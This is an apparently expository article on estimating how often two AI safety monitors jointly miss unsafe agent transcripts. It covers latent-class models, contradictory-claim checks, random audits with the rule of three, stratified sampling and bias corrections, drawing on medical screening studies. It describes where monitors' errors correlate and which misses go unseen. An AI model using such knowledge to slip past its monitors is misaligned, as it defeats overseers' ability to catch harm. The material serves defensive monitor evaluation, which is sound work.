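Latent-class models estimate error rates without any labels. They treat the true status of each case as unknown and find the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) applied this idea to patient records. The method starts with a guess about each case's true status, such as the majority opinion, and calculates how often each observer would be wrong if that guess were right. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats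 both steps until the numbers barely change. The standard version assumes that, among cases with the same true status, observers make mistakes independently.

Even with that assumption, two monitors and one batch of transcripts provide too little information. Walter and Irwig count five unknowns: two false-positive rates, two false-negative rates and the share of cases that are truly positive. The table of verdicts has four counts, but they must add up to the known total, so it supplies only three equations.

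For A and B, very different explanations fit the verdicts exactly.

| | If neither monitor raises false alarms | If neither monitor misses anything |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe transcripts in the batch | 1,575 | 398 |
| A's sensitivity | 44% | 100% |
| B's sensitivity | 57% | 100% |
| Shared misses | 375 | 0 |

Each column predicts 400 transcripts flagged by both monitors, 300 by A alone, 500 by B alone and 98,800 by neither. Labels on the disagreements rule out both columns, because the reviewers found both false alarms and misses among them.

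A full description of the batch needs seven independent numbers, and labeling every flagged transcript supplies only six. Capture-recapture supplies the seventh by assuming that the monitors flag unsafe cases independently of each other. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence*, describe the same gap for two dependent medical tests when nobody has checked the people who were negative on both. They fill it with prior assumptions about the tests' sensitivities, so the answer depends partly on what the researchers believed beforehand.

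### Adding a third monitor or a second population

Adding a third monitor brings both the unknowns and the equations to seven. In Walter and Irwig's example, three radiologists read chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three called 1,513 of the X-rays clear. The model estimates that 5.4% of the men had thickening and that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of those cases. Multiplying these rates implies that only about two men had thickening that all three readers missed.

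However, estimating the seven unknowns uses all seven equations, leaving none to test the model. Walter and Irwig acknowledge that the results are also consistent with two of the readers making correlated errors. A fourth reader would make it possible to check the model's fit, although they warn that this check may not detect much.

Correlated errors make the estimated error rates too low and can also change which monitor appears least accurate. Suppose a developer adds a monitor C that uses the same underlying model as B. When B and C make the same mistake and A is right, a latent-class model tends to treat the majority's answer as correct and count an error against A. B could then appear more accurate than A only because C repeats B's mistakes.

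Adding monitors doesn't necessarily solve this, since the nine AI judges that Kohli tested provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. The judges often saw contradictions between sentences where there were none, and this mistake accounted for 51% of the wrong answers on items that all nine got wrong. A latent-class model would tend to infer that shared wrong answers like these are correct.

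Some models also estimate the correlation, but they need more verdicts on each case. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) works out how many are needed for repeated ratings by language models. Three ratings per item are too few, four can leave two possible solutions, and five or more are enough. This result depends on the correlation having the form the model assumes.

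The other option is to add a second population. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows that two tests are enough if researchers use both in two populations where the disease is not equally common. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six equations and six unknowns.

Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the tine, in a school district and a sanatorium. The model estimates that the Mantoux test misses 3.4% of cases and the tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates are close to these rates but reverse the order of the tests. The differences between the tests are small enough to be chance, so the example supports the estimated rates but doesn't show that the method can rank two similar tests.

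Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It isn't clearly reasonable for two skin tests, or for two monitors that read the same transcript.

A developer could use coding tasks and office work as the two populations, but a monitor's sensitivity may differ between them. Setia and colleagues' record judge caught 68% of harms in the file system and 23% in the browser. Synthetic attacks would provide a population with many more unsafe cases than real traffic, but the attacks may be easier to catch.

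*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested Dawid and Skene's method on language models judging whether claims were true. Two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes, so their shared error rate shouldn't exceed the method's estimate of that model's error rate. But when the researchers checked the models' yes-or-no answers against the correct labels, the shared error rate exceeded the estimate for 132 of 379 pairs. On claims about film reviews, it did so for 51 of 78 pairs.

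### Asking about two claims that can't both be true

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that doesn't assume independence. They give each model two contradictory claims, exactly one of which is true, and ask about each separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is false.

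Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". They both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. Their rate of shared error is 10%, and the 6 shared contradictions prove that it is at least 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepted only the false claim, so these don't count as shared contradictions.

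The proof looks at one pair at a time:

- If both models accept both claims, they share an error whichever claim is false.
- If there is exactly one claim that both accept, they share an error if it is false and none if it is true.
- If there is no claim that both accept, they can't share an error of this kind.

The number of shared errors is therefore at least the number of pairs in the first group and at most the number in the first two groups together. Either extreme could be correct, because the verdicts alone don't show which claims are true. No analysis of the same verdicts can narrow the range without further assumptions.

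The upper limit is usually too high to be useful. For the models' yes-or-no answers, it was typically 71–94% on the four datasets with contradictory pairs, while the true rate of shared error was typically 2–33%.

### What contradictory claims reveal about monitors

For a monitor, the two claims could be "the agent did something unsafe" and "the agent did nothing unsafe". A monitor that clears an unsafe transcript accepts the second claim, which is false. When both monitors clear the same unsafe transcript, they have a shared miss.

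But on a safe transcript, the first claim is the false one, and accepting it is a false alarm. Suppose A and B both accept both claims on 50 of the 100,000 transcripts. They have certainly made 50 shared errors, but so few transcripts in the batch are unsafe that all 50 errors might be false alarms on safe ones. The guaranteed minimum for s is therefore still zero until somebody reads those 50 transcripts, which would be a sensible place to start.

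The guarantee also requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true. Definite facts meet this requirement, such as whether the agent deleted a file it had not created, or whether the user approved a payment before the agent sent it. "The agent was honest" and "the agent lied" are not a valid pair, because an agent that left something out might have done neither. Questions about severity or good judgment have the same problem unless the developer's rules assign every borderline case to one side. Gorbett and colleagues warn that a badly formed pair can make the supposed minimum too high.

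A developer would also have to prompt each monitor with a second, opposite question about every transcript, which would roughly double the cost of running it. A monitor that only produces a risk score can't be prompted this way.

### Results for 15 language models

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They read each model's judgment in two ways, from its yes-or-no answer and from a probe trained on its internal activations. The table shows how much of the shared error the contradictions revealed.

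| Judgment taken from | Short facts | Questions about a passage | Whether one text implies another | Film reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model's answer | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Model's answer, with bias toward "yes" removed | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Probe | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |

The high figures in the first row come partly from models that answered yes too often and so accepted both claims in a pair. After the researchers adjusted the threshold so that the models' answers accepted as many claims as the probes did, the check missed most of the shared errors on three of the four datasets. The probes had learned from both claims in each pair, so they tended to be consistent even when wrong. A monitor that never contradicts itself would pass this check no matter how many misses it shared with another monitor.

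Across all the tests, both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of adjusted answers. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were no less correlated (0.28 for probes, 0.25 for answers). A developer that replaces a text-reading monitor with one that reads activations may therefore get fewer shared misses, but shouldn't assume that the two kinds of monitor fail independently. The study didn't test pairs made up of one probe and one answer.

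Pairing models from different families had little effect on the rate of shared error. With one type of probe, the rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, although the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another type, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35. This is partly because two of the families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Excluding them left the rates for the first type of probe unchanged, while the second type had a rate of 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs. Rates for individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more from measuring particular monitors than from checking who made them.

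Lowering the correlation could help more when the monitors are accurate. In this study, about half of the shared error would have occurred even if the models had erred independently, and a lower correlation can't reduce that half. If A misses 10% of unsafe cases and B misses 5%, independent errors would produce only 5 shared misses per 1,000 unsafe cases. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would then reduce shared misses from about 29 to 22 per 1,000, or by nearly a quarter.

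### Predicting which agreed verdicts are wrong

Contradictions don't reveal shared errors that look consistent, so Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find them. The detector uses both models' activations to rank the claims both models accepted by how likely they are to be false. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen shared error above a randomly chosen correct agreement. Guessing would score 0.5.

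The detector scored 0.82 when the researchers trained and tested it on the same dataset, but between 0.64 and 0.66 on datasets it had not seen. On short facts, the top tenth of its ranking contained 78% of the shared errors if it had been trained on similar facts and 38% if it hadn't. With the type of probe that gave the 0.82, it did worse than guessing in 67 of 428 tests on new datasets. If a developer's agents start doing a new kind of work, the detector could similarly direct reviewers to the wrong transcripts.

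Using both models' activations together didn't help much. A detector that used only the better model's activations did slightly better, and an ordinary probe for whether claims were true scored higher still, at 0.90. A developer with enough labels to train a good detector of shared misses may be better off using them to train a better monitor.

A simpler ranking needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It sorts claims by how close the less confident of the two probes was to its threshold, with the closest first. This ranking scored 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe, which is better than the detector did on new datasets. About 23% of the claims in its top tenth were shared errors, compared with 10% of all the claims that both probes accepted.

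The equivalent for A and B is to start with the cleared transcripts that came closest to being flagged. If there are 210 shared misses, reviewers reading at random would find one in about every 470 transcripts. Reading in this order, with the same improvement as in the study, they would find one in about every 200. Most of the shared misses would still be outside the top tenth of the ranking, and transcripts that both monitors confidently cleared would come last.

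### Listing every possible set of errors

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses logic alone. For every possible number of correct answers of each type, the method lists the scores each judge could have, given its verdicts. If none of these possibilities has every judge meeting a required standard, at least one judge must fall short. In an example with 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, the method proves that GPT-4 and a panel of human graders can't both have been right more than half the time on every type of answer, but it doesn't show which of them fell short.

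The same reasoning can sometimes show that A and B don't both meet a standard before anyone reads a transcript. Suppose the developer wants each monitor to catch at least 90% of unsafe cases and flag at most 0.3% of safe ones. A flagged only 700 transcripts, so if it meets the first requirement, at most 777 are unsafe. If both monitors met both requirements, they would make at most about 750 errors in total. But they disagree on 800 transcripts, and one of them is wrong each time, so at least one monitor fails the standard.

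This conclusion holds however strongly the errors are correlated, because the list includes every possible correlation. The method can't estimate s, because labeling the disagreements doesn't remove any possible value of s from the list. If A and B had given the same verdict on every transcript, the list would include the possibility that both were perfect.

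## Sampling agreed cases for audit

A random sample of the agreed transcripts can put an upper limit on the number of shared misses without assuming anything about how the monitors' errors are related. Labels on flagged transcripts can't set such a limit, however many there are. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that passes some items on for review and excludes the rest. Labels on the reviewed items are equally consistent with every excluded item being harmless and with every excluded item being unsafe. A method that has to be right in both cases can't rule out any number of misses, so some labels must come from the excluded items.

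### Transcripts that both monitors flagged

Suppose reviewers read 100 of the 400 agreed-flagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find that 75 are unsafe. The estimate of t is 75% of 400, or 300. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × 400 × √(0.75 × 0.25/100 × (1 − 100/400)) ≈ 29,

so t is probably between 271 and 329. The last factor narrows the margin because the reviewers have already read a quarter of the group.

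B's sensitivity is then between 1.08 and 1.10 times A's, compared with a range of 1.07 to 2 from the disagreements alone. B's false-positive rate is between 1.43 and 1.50 times A's. If nearly all traffic is safe, A's false-positive rate is at most 0.40% and B's is at least 0.51%, so we can still tell that only A meets a limit of 0.5%. One reviewer can read the 100 sampled cases in about 17 hours, instead of 67.

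Some questions need even fewer labels, such as whether t is above 75, where A overtakes B on precision. If reviewers read ten of these transcripts and seven are unsafe, t is almost certainly above 75, because a result like that would occur less than 0.1% of the time if t were 75 or lower.

The sample has to be random. Reviewers who check flags as part of their normal work may start with the most severe ones, and the share of unsafe cases among those would be higher than in the whole group.

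### The rule of three

Unsafe transcripts are much rarer among the 98,800 that both monitors cleared, so a sample may contain none. If a share p of the group is unsafe, the chance that n random transcripts are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. When the sample contains no unsafe transcripts, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the limit is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

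If reviewers read 3,000 agreed-clear transcripts and all are safe, up to 0.1% of the group could still be unsafe, which is about 99 shared misses. (An exact calculation, which accounts for reviewers never drawing the same transcript twice, gives 97.) If t is 300, the monitors together caught 390 unsafe transcripts, so the batch contains 390 to 489. A's sensitivity is therefore 67% to 85%, B's is 74% to 92%, and B's lead is 6.1 to 7.7 percentage points.

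Reading only the sample of 100 agreed-flagged transcripts instead of all 400 widens these ranges slightly, to 65–86% for A and 72–93% for B. Lawyers who search large document collections face the same problem. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes how to estimate a search's sensitivity from one random sample of the documents it retrieved and another of those it didn't.

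If there really were 210 shared misses, the 3,000 transcripts would contain about 6 of them. The estimate of s would be 198, with a 95% interval of roughly 73 to 430, which would put B's sensitivity between 44% and 78%. Finding even one or two misses can raise the upper limit a lot. In an example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter excludes 70,000 sentences and reviewers read 300 of them. At 97.5% confidence, the filter could have missed up to 853 relevant sentences if reviewers find none in the sample, 1,287 if they find one and 1,668 if they find two.

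Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, report rule-of-three limits for AI judges that check answers against source documents. They reviewed 25 answers that the judges seemed to have flagged wrongly and found no genuine false alarms, so the upper limit is about 12%. They also found no missed errors in 31 answers that, according to the automatic labels, the judges had correctly cleared, which gives a limit of about 10%. But they chose the cases to represent particular kinds of answer, and they warn that the review doesn't estimate how common false alarms are overall. The rule of three applies only to the group from which the sample was drawn at random.

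A measured miss rate can meet its target even when the upper limit on that rate does not. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested AI judges on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, in 92 settings with different targets for the miss rate. In 42 settings, the measured rate met the target but the upper limit exceeded it. In one of those 42, the target was 20%, the measured rate was 13.8% and the upper limit was 26.4%. The measured rate and the upper limit both met the target in 26 settings, and in the other 24 the judge's rule was to block everything.

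### Audits of women who tested negative twice

Researchers have audited agreed negatives in studies of cervical cancer screening. In ATHENA, a US study of more than 47,000 women described in *Approaches to triage optimization in HPV primary screening*, doctors examined women who were positive on an HPV or Pap test and a random subset of those who were negative on both.

Bigras and de Marval (2005), in *The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal*, used the same design in Switzerland. They gave 13,842 women both tests, and 12,508 were negative on both. They invited up to 700 of these women, chosen at random, for a biopsy. Of these, 502 were biopsied, and none had a high-grade precancerous lesion. They reported a sensitivity of 97% for the HPV test, with a 95% interval of 91.8% to 99.4%.

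That interval is much too narrow if it is meant to cover lesions that both tests missed. Finding 0 out of 502 is consistent, by the rule of three, with up to 75 such lesions among the 12,508 women. The two tests together found about 104 lesions, after adjustment for women who tested positive but had no usable biopsy, and the HPV test found about 101 of them. If both tests missed another 75, the HPV test's sensitivity would be about 56%.

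Bigras and de Marval also cite two other studies, which bring the total to 1,926 biopsies with no high-grade lesions. If the women in all three studies were similar, the limit falls to about 20 missed lesions and the HPV test's sensitivity is at least 82%. The limit also assumes that the women who declined a biopsy were no more likely to have a lesion than those who accepted.

### Labels needed for rare harm

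The table shows how many randomly chosen agreed-clear transcripts reviewers would have to read, without finding an unsafe one, to rule out a given number of shared misses with 95% confidence. It again assumes that t is 300.

| Shared misses to rule out | Labels | One reviewer's time | A's sensitivity is at least | B's sensitivity is at least |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 or more | 296 | 1 week | 24% | 26% |
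| 300 or more | 982 | 4 weeks | 48% | 52% |
| 100 or more | 2,916 | 12 weeks | 67% | 74% |
| 30 or more | 9,389 | 39 weeks | 79% | 86% |
| 10 or more | 25,576 | 2 years | 83% | 90% |

If unsafe transcripts were a tenth as common, the monitors would have found 39 instead of 390. Reviewers would then need almost nine times as many labels to show that B catches about three-quarters of all unsafe transcripts, because they would have to rule out 10 shared misses instead of 100.

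A better-designed audit would still have to read hundreds of transcripts. Suppose an audit wrongly rules out 100 or more shared misses at most 5% of the time, and nearly always rules them out when there are no shared misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that when there are no shared misses, this audit must read at least about 940 of the 98,800 transcripts on average, which is about a third of what the simple random sample needs.

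In the proof, 100 unsafe transcripts are placed at random among the 98,800. If an auditor reads T transcripts, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 is at most 100T/98,800. An auditor who finds none has the same evidence as in a batch with no misses, and so reaches the same conclusion. To be wrong at most 5% of the time, the auditor must therefore read at least 95% of 988 transcripts, or about 939. This holds even if the auditor uses earlier labels to choose which transcript to read next. An audit could need fewer labels if the developer assumed that misses are concentrated in certain places, but its limit would then depend on that assumption.

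Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. If they wrongly call 1% of safe transcripts unsafe, they will report about 30 unsafe transcripts in a sample of 3,000 that contains none, and the developer will estimate nearly 1,000 shared misses. A second reviewer should therefore check every transcript that the first calls unsafe. This won't catch unsafe transcripts that the first reviewer calls safe. If reviewers recognize only 80% of the unsafe transcripts they read, a sample with no reported harm could still leave as many as about 124 shared misses, instead of 99.

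The developer must also choose the monitors and their thresholds before seeing the audit labels. If it finds six shared misses and retrains B to catch them, it can no longer use the same sample to estimate how much the new B misses and has to draw another.

### Sampling high-scoring transcripts more heavily

Reviewers can find more shared misses by reading a larger share of the cleared transcripts that scored closest to the flagging threshold. They divide the transcripts into strata by score and label a random sample from each. To estimate the total number of shared misses, they add up the labels, weighting each by the inverse of its transcript's chance of selection. This is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

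Suppose one stratum is the 2,000 agreed-clear transcripts with the highest scores, and the other is the remaining 96,800. Reviewers read 1,000 transcripts from the first stratum and find 75 unsafe, then read 2,000 from the second and find none. Each unsafe transcript in the first stratum counts as 2, because reviewers read half of that stratum, so the estimate of s is 150. One unsafe transcript in the second stratum would have added 48.4 to the estimate.

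The table compares ways to use 3,000 labels, assuming that 7.5% of the high-scoring group is unsafe and reviewers find no unsafe cases in the rest. Every limit in the last column holds with at least 95% confidence. When reviewers sample both groups, each group's limit has to hold with 97.5% confidence, which changes the 3 in the rule of three to about 3.7.

| Labels | Unsafe found | Upper limit, top 2,000 | Upper limit, other 96,800 | Upper limit, all |
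|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,000 at random from the whole group | 5 | | | 346 |
| 500 from the top, 2,500 from the rest | 38 | 198 | 143 | 341 |
| 1,000 from the top, 2,000 from the rest | 75 | 175 | 179 | 354 |
| 2,000 from the top, 1,000 from the rest | 150 | 150 | 290 | 440 |

Reading more high-scoring transcripts turns up many more shared misses, but it hardly lowers the upper limit and can raise it. In the third row, the upper limit is 204 above the estimate of 150, and 179 of those 204 come from the low-scoring transcripts, where reviewers found nothing. The extra finds mainly raise the lower limit, which is about 131 shared misses with 75 finds, compared with about 65 with the 5 finds from a plain random sample.

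Score-based sampling is weakest where both monitors are confidently wrong. If neither monitor's instructions mention some kind of harm, both will probably give low scores to transcripts that contain it, and each transcript in the third row has only a 1 in 48 chance of being read. A developer can reduce this problem by also basing strata on facts that don't depend on the monitors' judgment, such as whether the agent used a password or deleted files.

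In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues tested stratifying cases by model predictions to estimate the accuracy of image classifiers. Compared with simple random sampling, stratifying made the estimates about ten times as efficient on one dataset and about five times as efficient on another, but no more efficient on a third. Stratifying works best when the predictions are good at identifying which cases the classifier gets wrong.

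They also describe Neyman allocation, which divides the labels among the strata to make the estimate as precise as possible. Each stratum gets labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels, which is √(p(1 − p)) if a share p is unsafe. If the developer expects 150 shared misses in the top 2,000 and 60 in the rest, it should use about 540 of its 3,000 labels on the top group and 2,460 on the rest. If those expectations are correct, the standard error of its estimate of s is about 52, compared with 82 for a simple random sample.

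Neyman allocation depends on a good guess about p in each group, and Fogliato and colleagues warn that a bad guess can make the estimate less precise than simple random sampling. Suppose the developer expects only one shared miss in the low-scoring group. Neyman allocation then puts about 1,900 labels in the top group and 1,100 in the low-scoring group. If the top group actually has 10 shared misses and the low-scoring group has 200, the standard error is about 132.

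### Correcting for selective labeling

Combining labels from the disagreements and the two agreed groups also requires weighting. Suppose reviewers find 90 unsafe transcripts among all 800 disagreements, 75 in a sample of 100 agreed-flagged transcripts, and 6 in a sample of 3,000 agreed-clear ones. A flagged 105 of these 171 unsafe transcripts and B flagged 135, which would suggest sensitivities of 61% and 79%. But these figures give the disagreements far too much weight, because reviewers labeled all of them and only a sample of the agreed cases. Weighting lowers the estimates to 56% for A and 61% for B, which narrows the gap from 18 points to 5.

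Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, and Begg and Greenes proposed a standard correction for it. The method takes the share of checked patients who are sick in each group of test results, applies it to everyone in that group, and then calculates sensitivity and specificity from the totals. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

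| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Diseased among those biopsied | Estimated diseased in the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among only the patients who had a biopsy, the scan seems to detect 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. After the correction, that estimate falls to 67 of 117, or 57%, while specificity rises from 58% to 91%. In *A cross‐sectional study on HPV testing with type 16/18 genotyping*, a similar adjustment raised specificity from 50% to 92% among women aged 25 to 49.

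The method extends easily to more than two tests. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a study in India, sorted 2,331 women by the eight possible combinations of results from three tests, then weighted those who had a biopsy to represent the others in their group. A developer comparing three monitors could sort cases and weight the labeled ones in the same way.

Cronin and Vickers mainly argue that the corrected sensitivity is unreliable when reviewers find very few missed cases. If only 2 of the 40 patients with normal scans had been sick, rather than 5, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. With 1 it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. They cite a published HPV test study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. A single missed case would have reduced that figure to 70%. For A, finding 0, 1 or 2 unsafe transcripts in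 the sample of 3,000 gives estimates of 85%, 78% and 72%. If the developer finds no shared misses, it should therefore report the range from the rule of three as well as the corrected estimate.

The correction also assumes that only the test results affected which cases were checked. This would be false if reviewers opened some cleared transcripts because a customer had complained. *Comparative accuracy of cervical cancer screening strategies in healthy asymptomatic women*, a review of many such studies, warns that when the reasons for missing biopsies are complicated, these methods may not even move an estimate in the right direction. A developer avoids this problem by choosing its sample at random and reading all of it.

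### A third monitor and incident reports

A third monitor can help reviewers find shared misses with less reading than random sampling requires if it uses different evidence from A and B. Suppose monitor C inspects the files that agents leave behind and flags 500 of the agreed-clear transcripts, and reviewers find that 40 of those are unsafe. Then s is at least 40. This doesn't give an upper limit on s, because C may have missed some of the same transcripts as A and B. To get one, the developer has to treat C's 500 flags as one stratum and sample the other 98,300 transcripts at random.

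*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows how much it can help to combine monitors that use different evidence. The study took correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital records system and made 416 faulty copies, each with one clinical error. A majority vote of six AI judges caught 87% of the errors, and a rule-based checker with access to the full patient records caught 71%. Together they caught 97%. The 3% that both missed is slightly less than the 3.8% expected if their misses were independent. But combining the six judges was only slightly better than using the best one, because their mistakes largely overlapped. Ghafouri created both the checker and the errors, so the checker may do less well on errors that its designer didn't anticipate.

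Incident reports likewise give a minimum for s. If customers report five harmful actions in transcripts that both monitors cleared, and reviewers confirm them, there are at least five shared misses. To estimate the total, the developer would need to know what share of misses are reported, and harm that nobody notices is never reported.

Some cancer screening studies rely on similar evidence, counting people who are negative on both tests as healthy unless symptoms appear later. *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* (2014) points out that this overstates the tests' sensitivity and can make the worse test look better. In its simulations, 10% of sick people showed symptoms and one test referred far more of them for confirmation than the other. On average, the test that was worse at ranking sick people above healthy ones then appeared better at it.

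### Planted unsafe cases

Developers can also plant synthetic attacks and count how many both monitors clear. This takes little reading, and developers can plant hundreds of examples of harms that are very rare in real traffic. If none of 300 planted attacks is cleared by both monitors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for their shared miss rate on attacks produced in the same way.

The limit does not cover other attacks. Similarly, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that when a test uses altered versions of real items, such as paraphrases or misspellings, the result covers only the method of alteration the tester chose in advance.

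The overall miss rate on planted cases also depends on the mix of errors planted. On average, the judges in Ghafouri's study caught 99% of errors where a dose or measurement had the wrong unit, but only 49% of those where the agent misreported a clinical value. A developer could make the same monitor look excellent or poor by planting more of one kind than the other.

Ghafouri also compared each faulty record with the correct one it came from. This matters because a judge that flags everything will catch every planted error. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and were no better than chance at telling them from the faulty ones. When an error left the answer unchanged, no judge could do better than chance, since the two versions looked identical.

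Some monitoring methods use known unsafe cases to set the threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) reports that no known LLM monitoring tool guarantees a limit on missed detections. The paper proposes choosing the threshold from labeled examples to keep the miss rate below a set level, and finds that a strict level causes many false alarms. If the labeled examples are planted attacks, the guarantee has the same limitation.

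### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

An AI model could label all 98,800 agreed-clear transcripts, but its mistakes would bias the estimate of s. Prediction-powered inference uses a smaller set of human labels to measure and remove this bias. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) credits the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. In its simplest form, the estimate is

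share the AI calls unsafe − average of (AI label − human label) in the sample,

where an unsafe label counts as 1 and a safe label as 0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any sample size, provided that the human-labeled cases come from the same population as the rest. The difference estimator that Fogliato and colleagues describe, which comes from survey statistics, works in the same way.

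Suppose the AI calls 988 of the 98,800 transcripts unsafe, or 1%. People then label 3,000 of the transcripts, chosen at random. The AI had called 30 of these unsafe, but people judge only 6 of the 30 to be unsafe and find no others. The AI was therefore wrong about 24 of the 3,000, or 0.8%. Subtracting this from 1% gives a corrected share of 0.2%, or about 198 shared misses. The human labels alone give the same estimate, since 6 is 0.2% of 3,000.

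The AI labels make this estimate less precise, raising its standard error from about 81 to about 160, because the AI's mistakes are four times as common as unsafe transcripts. If the AI had been wrong on only 1 of the 3,000 transcripts, the standard error would have been about 33. When harm is rare, the method therefore helps only if the AI labeler makes very few mistakes.

Even then, it can't rule out unsafe transcripts that the AI, A and B all miss. The people in this example found no unsafe transcripts among the 2,970 that the AI cleared, but by the rule of three there could still be up to about 99 in the whole group. It may be better for people to read all 988 transcripts that the AI called unsafe and a random sample of the others.

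*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an alternative that assumes limits on how often the AI labeler makes each kind of mistake. This method improves precision most when there are few human labels, but it introduces a slight bias. The developer would need good reason to believe these limits hold, and the AI labeler's miss rate on transcripts that both monitors cleared is especially hard to know in advance.

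### Dividing a fixed label budget

A developer should divide its labels according to what it wants to claim. The table shows reasonable plans for a budget of up to 3,000 labels, which would take one reviewer about 12 weeks. The results assume that t is about 300 and that reviewers find nothing in the agreed-clear sample.

| Claim | Disagreements | Agreed-flagged | Agreed-clear | Result in the example |
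|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| B catches more, at an acceptable cost in false alarms | 800 | 0 | 0 | 30 more catches and 170 more false alarms |
| A monitor has higher precision or meets a limit on false positives | 800 | 100 | 0 | A has higher precision, and only A meets a 0.5% limit |
| B catches at least a given share of unsafe cases | 200 | 100 | 2,700 | At most about 110 shared misses, so B catches at least about 72% |
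| B catches more than A and at least a given share | 800 | 100 | 2,100 | At most about 141 shared misses, so B catches at least about 68% |

The percentages in the last two rows leave out sampling error in the other groups, and including it would lower them somewhat. F1 also depends on both agreed groups, but a developer that accepts a small tolerance may be able to choose between two monitors without any agreed-clear labels.

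A developer can adapt these plans to its own budget as follows:

1. Write down the claim and the result that would change the decision, then fix both monitors and their thresholds.
2. Label enough disagreements to compare A and B. If the claim is only about one monitor's sensitivity, a sample of about 200 is enough.
3. If the claim depends on t, label about 100 agreed-flagged transcripts at random.
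4. For a claim about sensitivity, calculate how many shared misses it allows. This is the monitor's catches divided by the target sensitivity, minus all the unsafe transcripts found so far.
5. Divide three times the size of the agreed-clear group by that number to get the required sample. If the budget is too small, lower the target before reading any of the sample.
6. Label the whole sample, even if the first results look good, and use weights to combine the groups.

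For B, with 360 catches and 390 unsafe transcripts found, a target of 70% allows 124 shared misses and requires about 2,400 agreed-clear labels. A target of 80% allows 60 misses and requires about 4,900 labels, and a target of 90% allows only 10 and requires over 25,000. These sample sizes are minimums, because a single unsafe transcript in the sample would raise the upper limit on shared misses above the number allowed. A developer that expects some shared misses should plan for a larger sample or a lower target.

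The developer can also spread the work over time. If reviewers read 250 random agreed-clear transcripts a month, they will have read 3,000 after a year. If they find no unsafe ones, at most about 1 in 1,000 of the year's agreed-clear transcripts were unsafe, provided each month's sample was proportional to its traffic.
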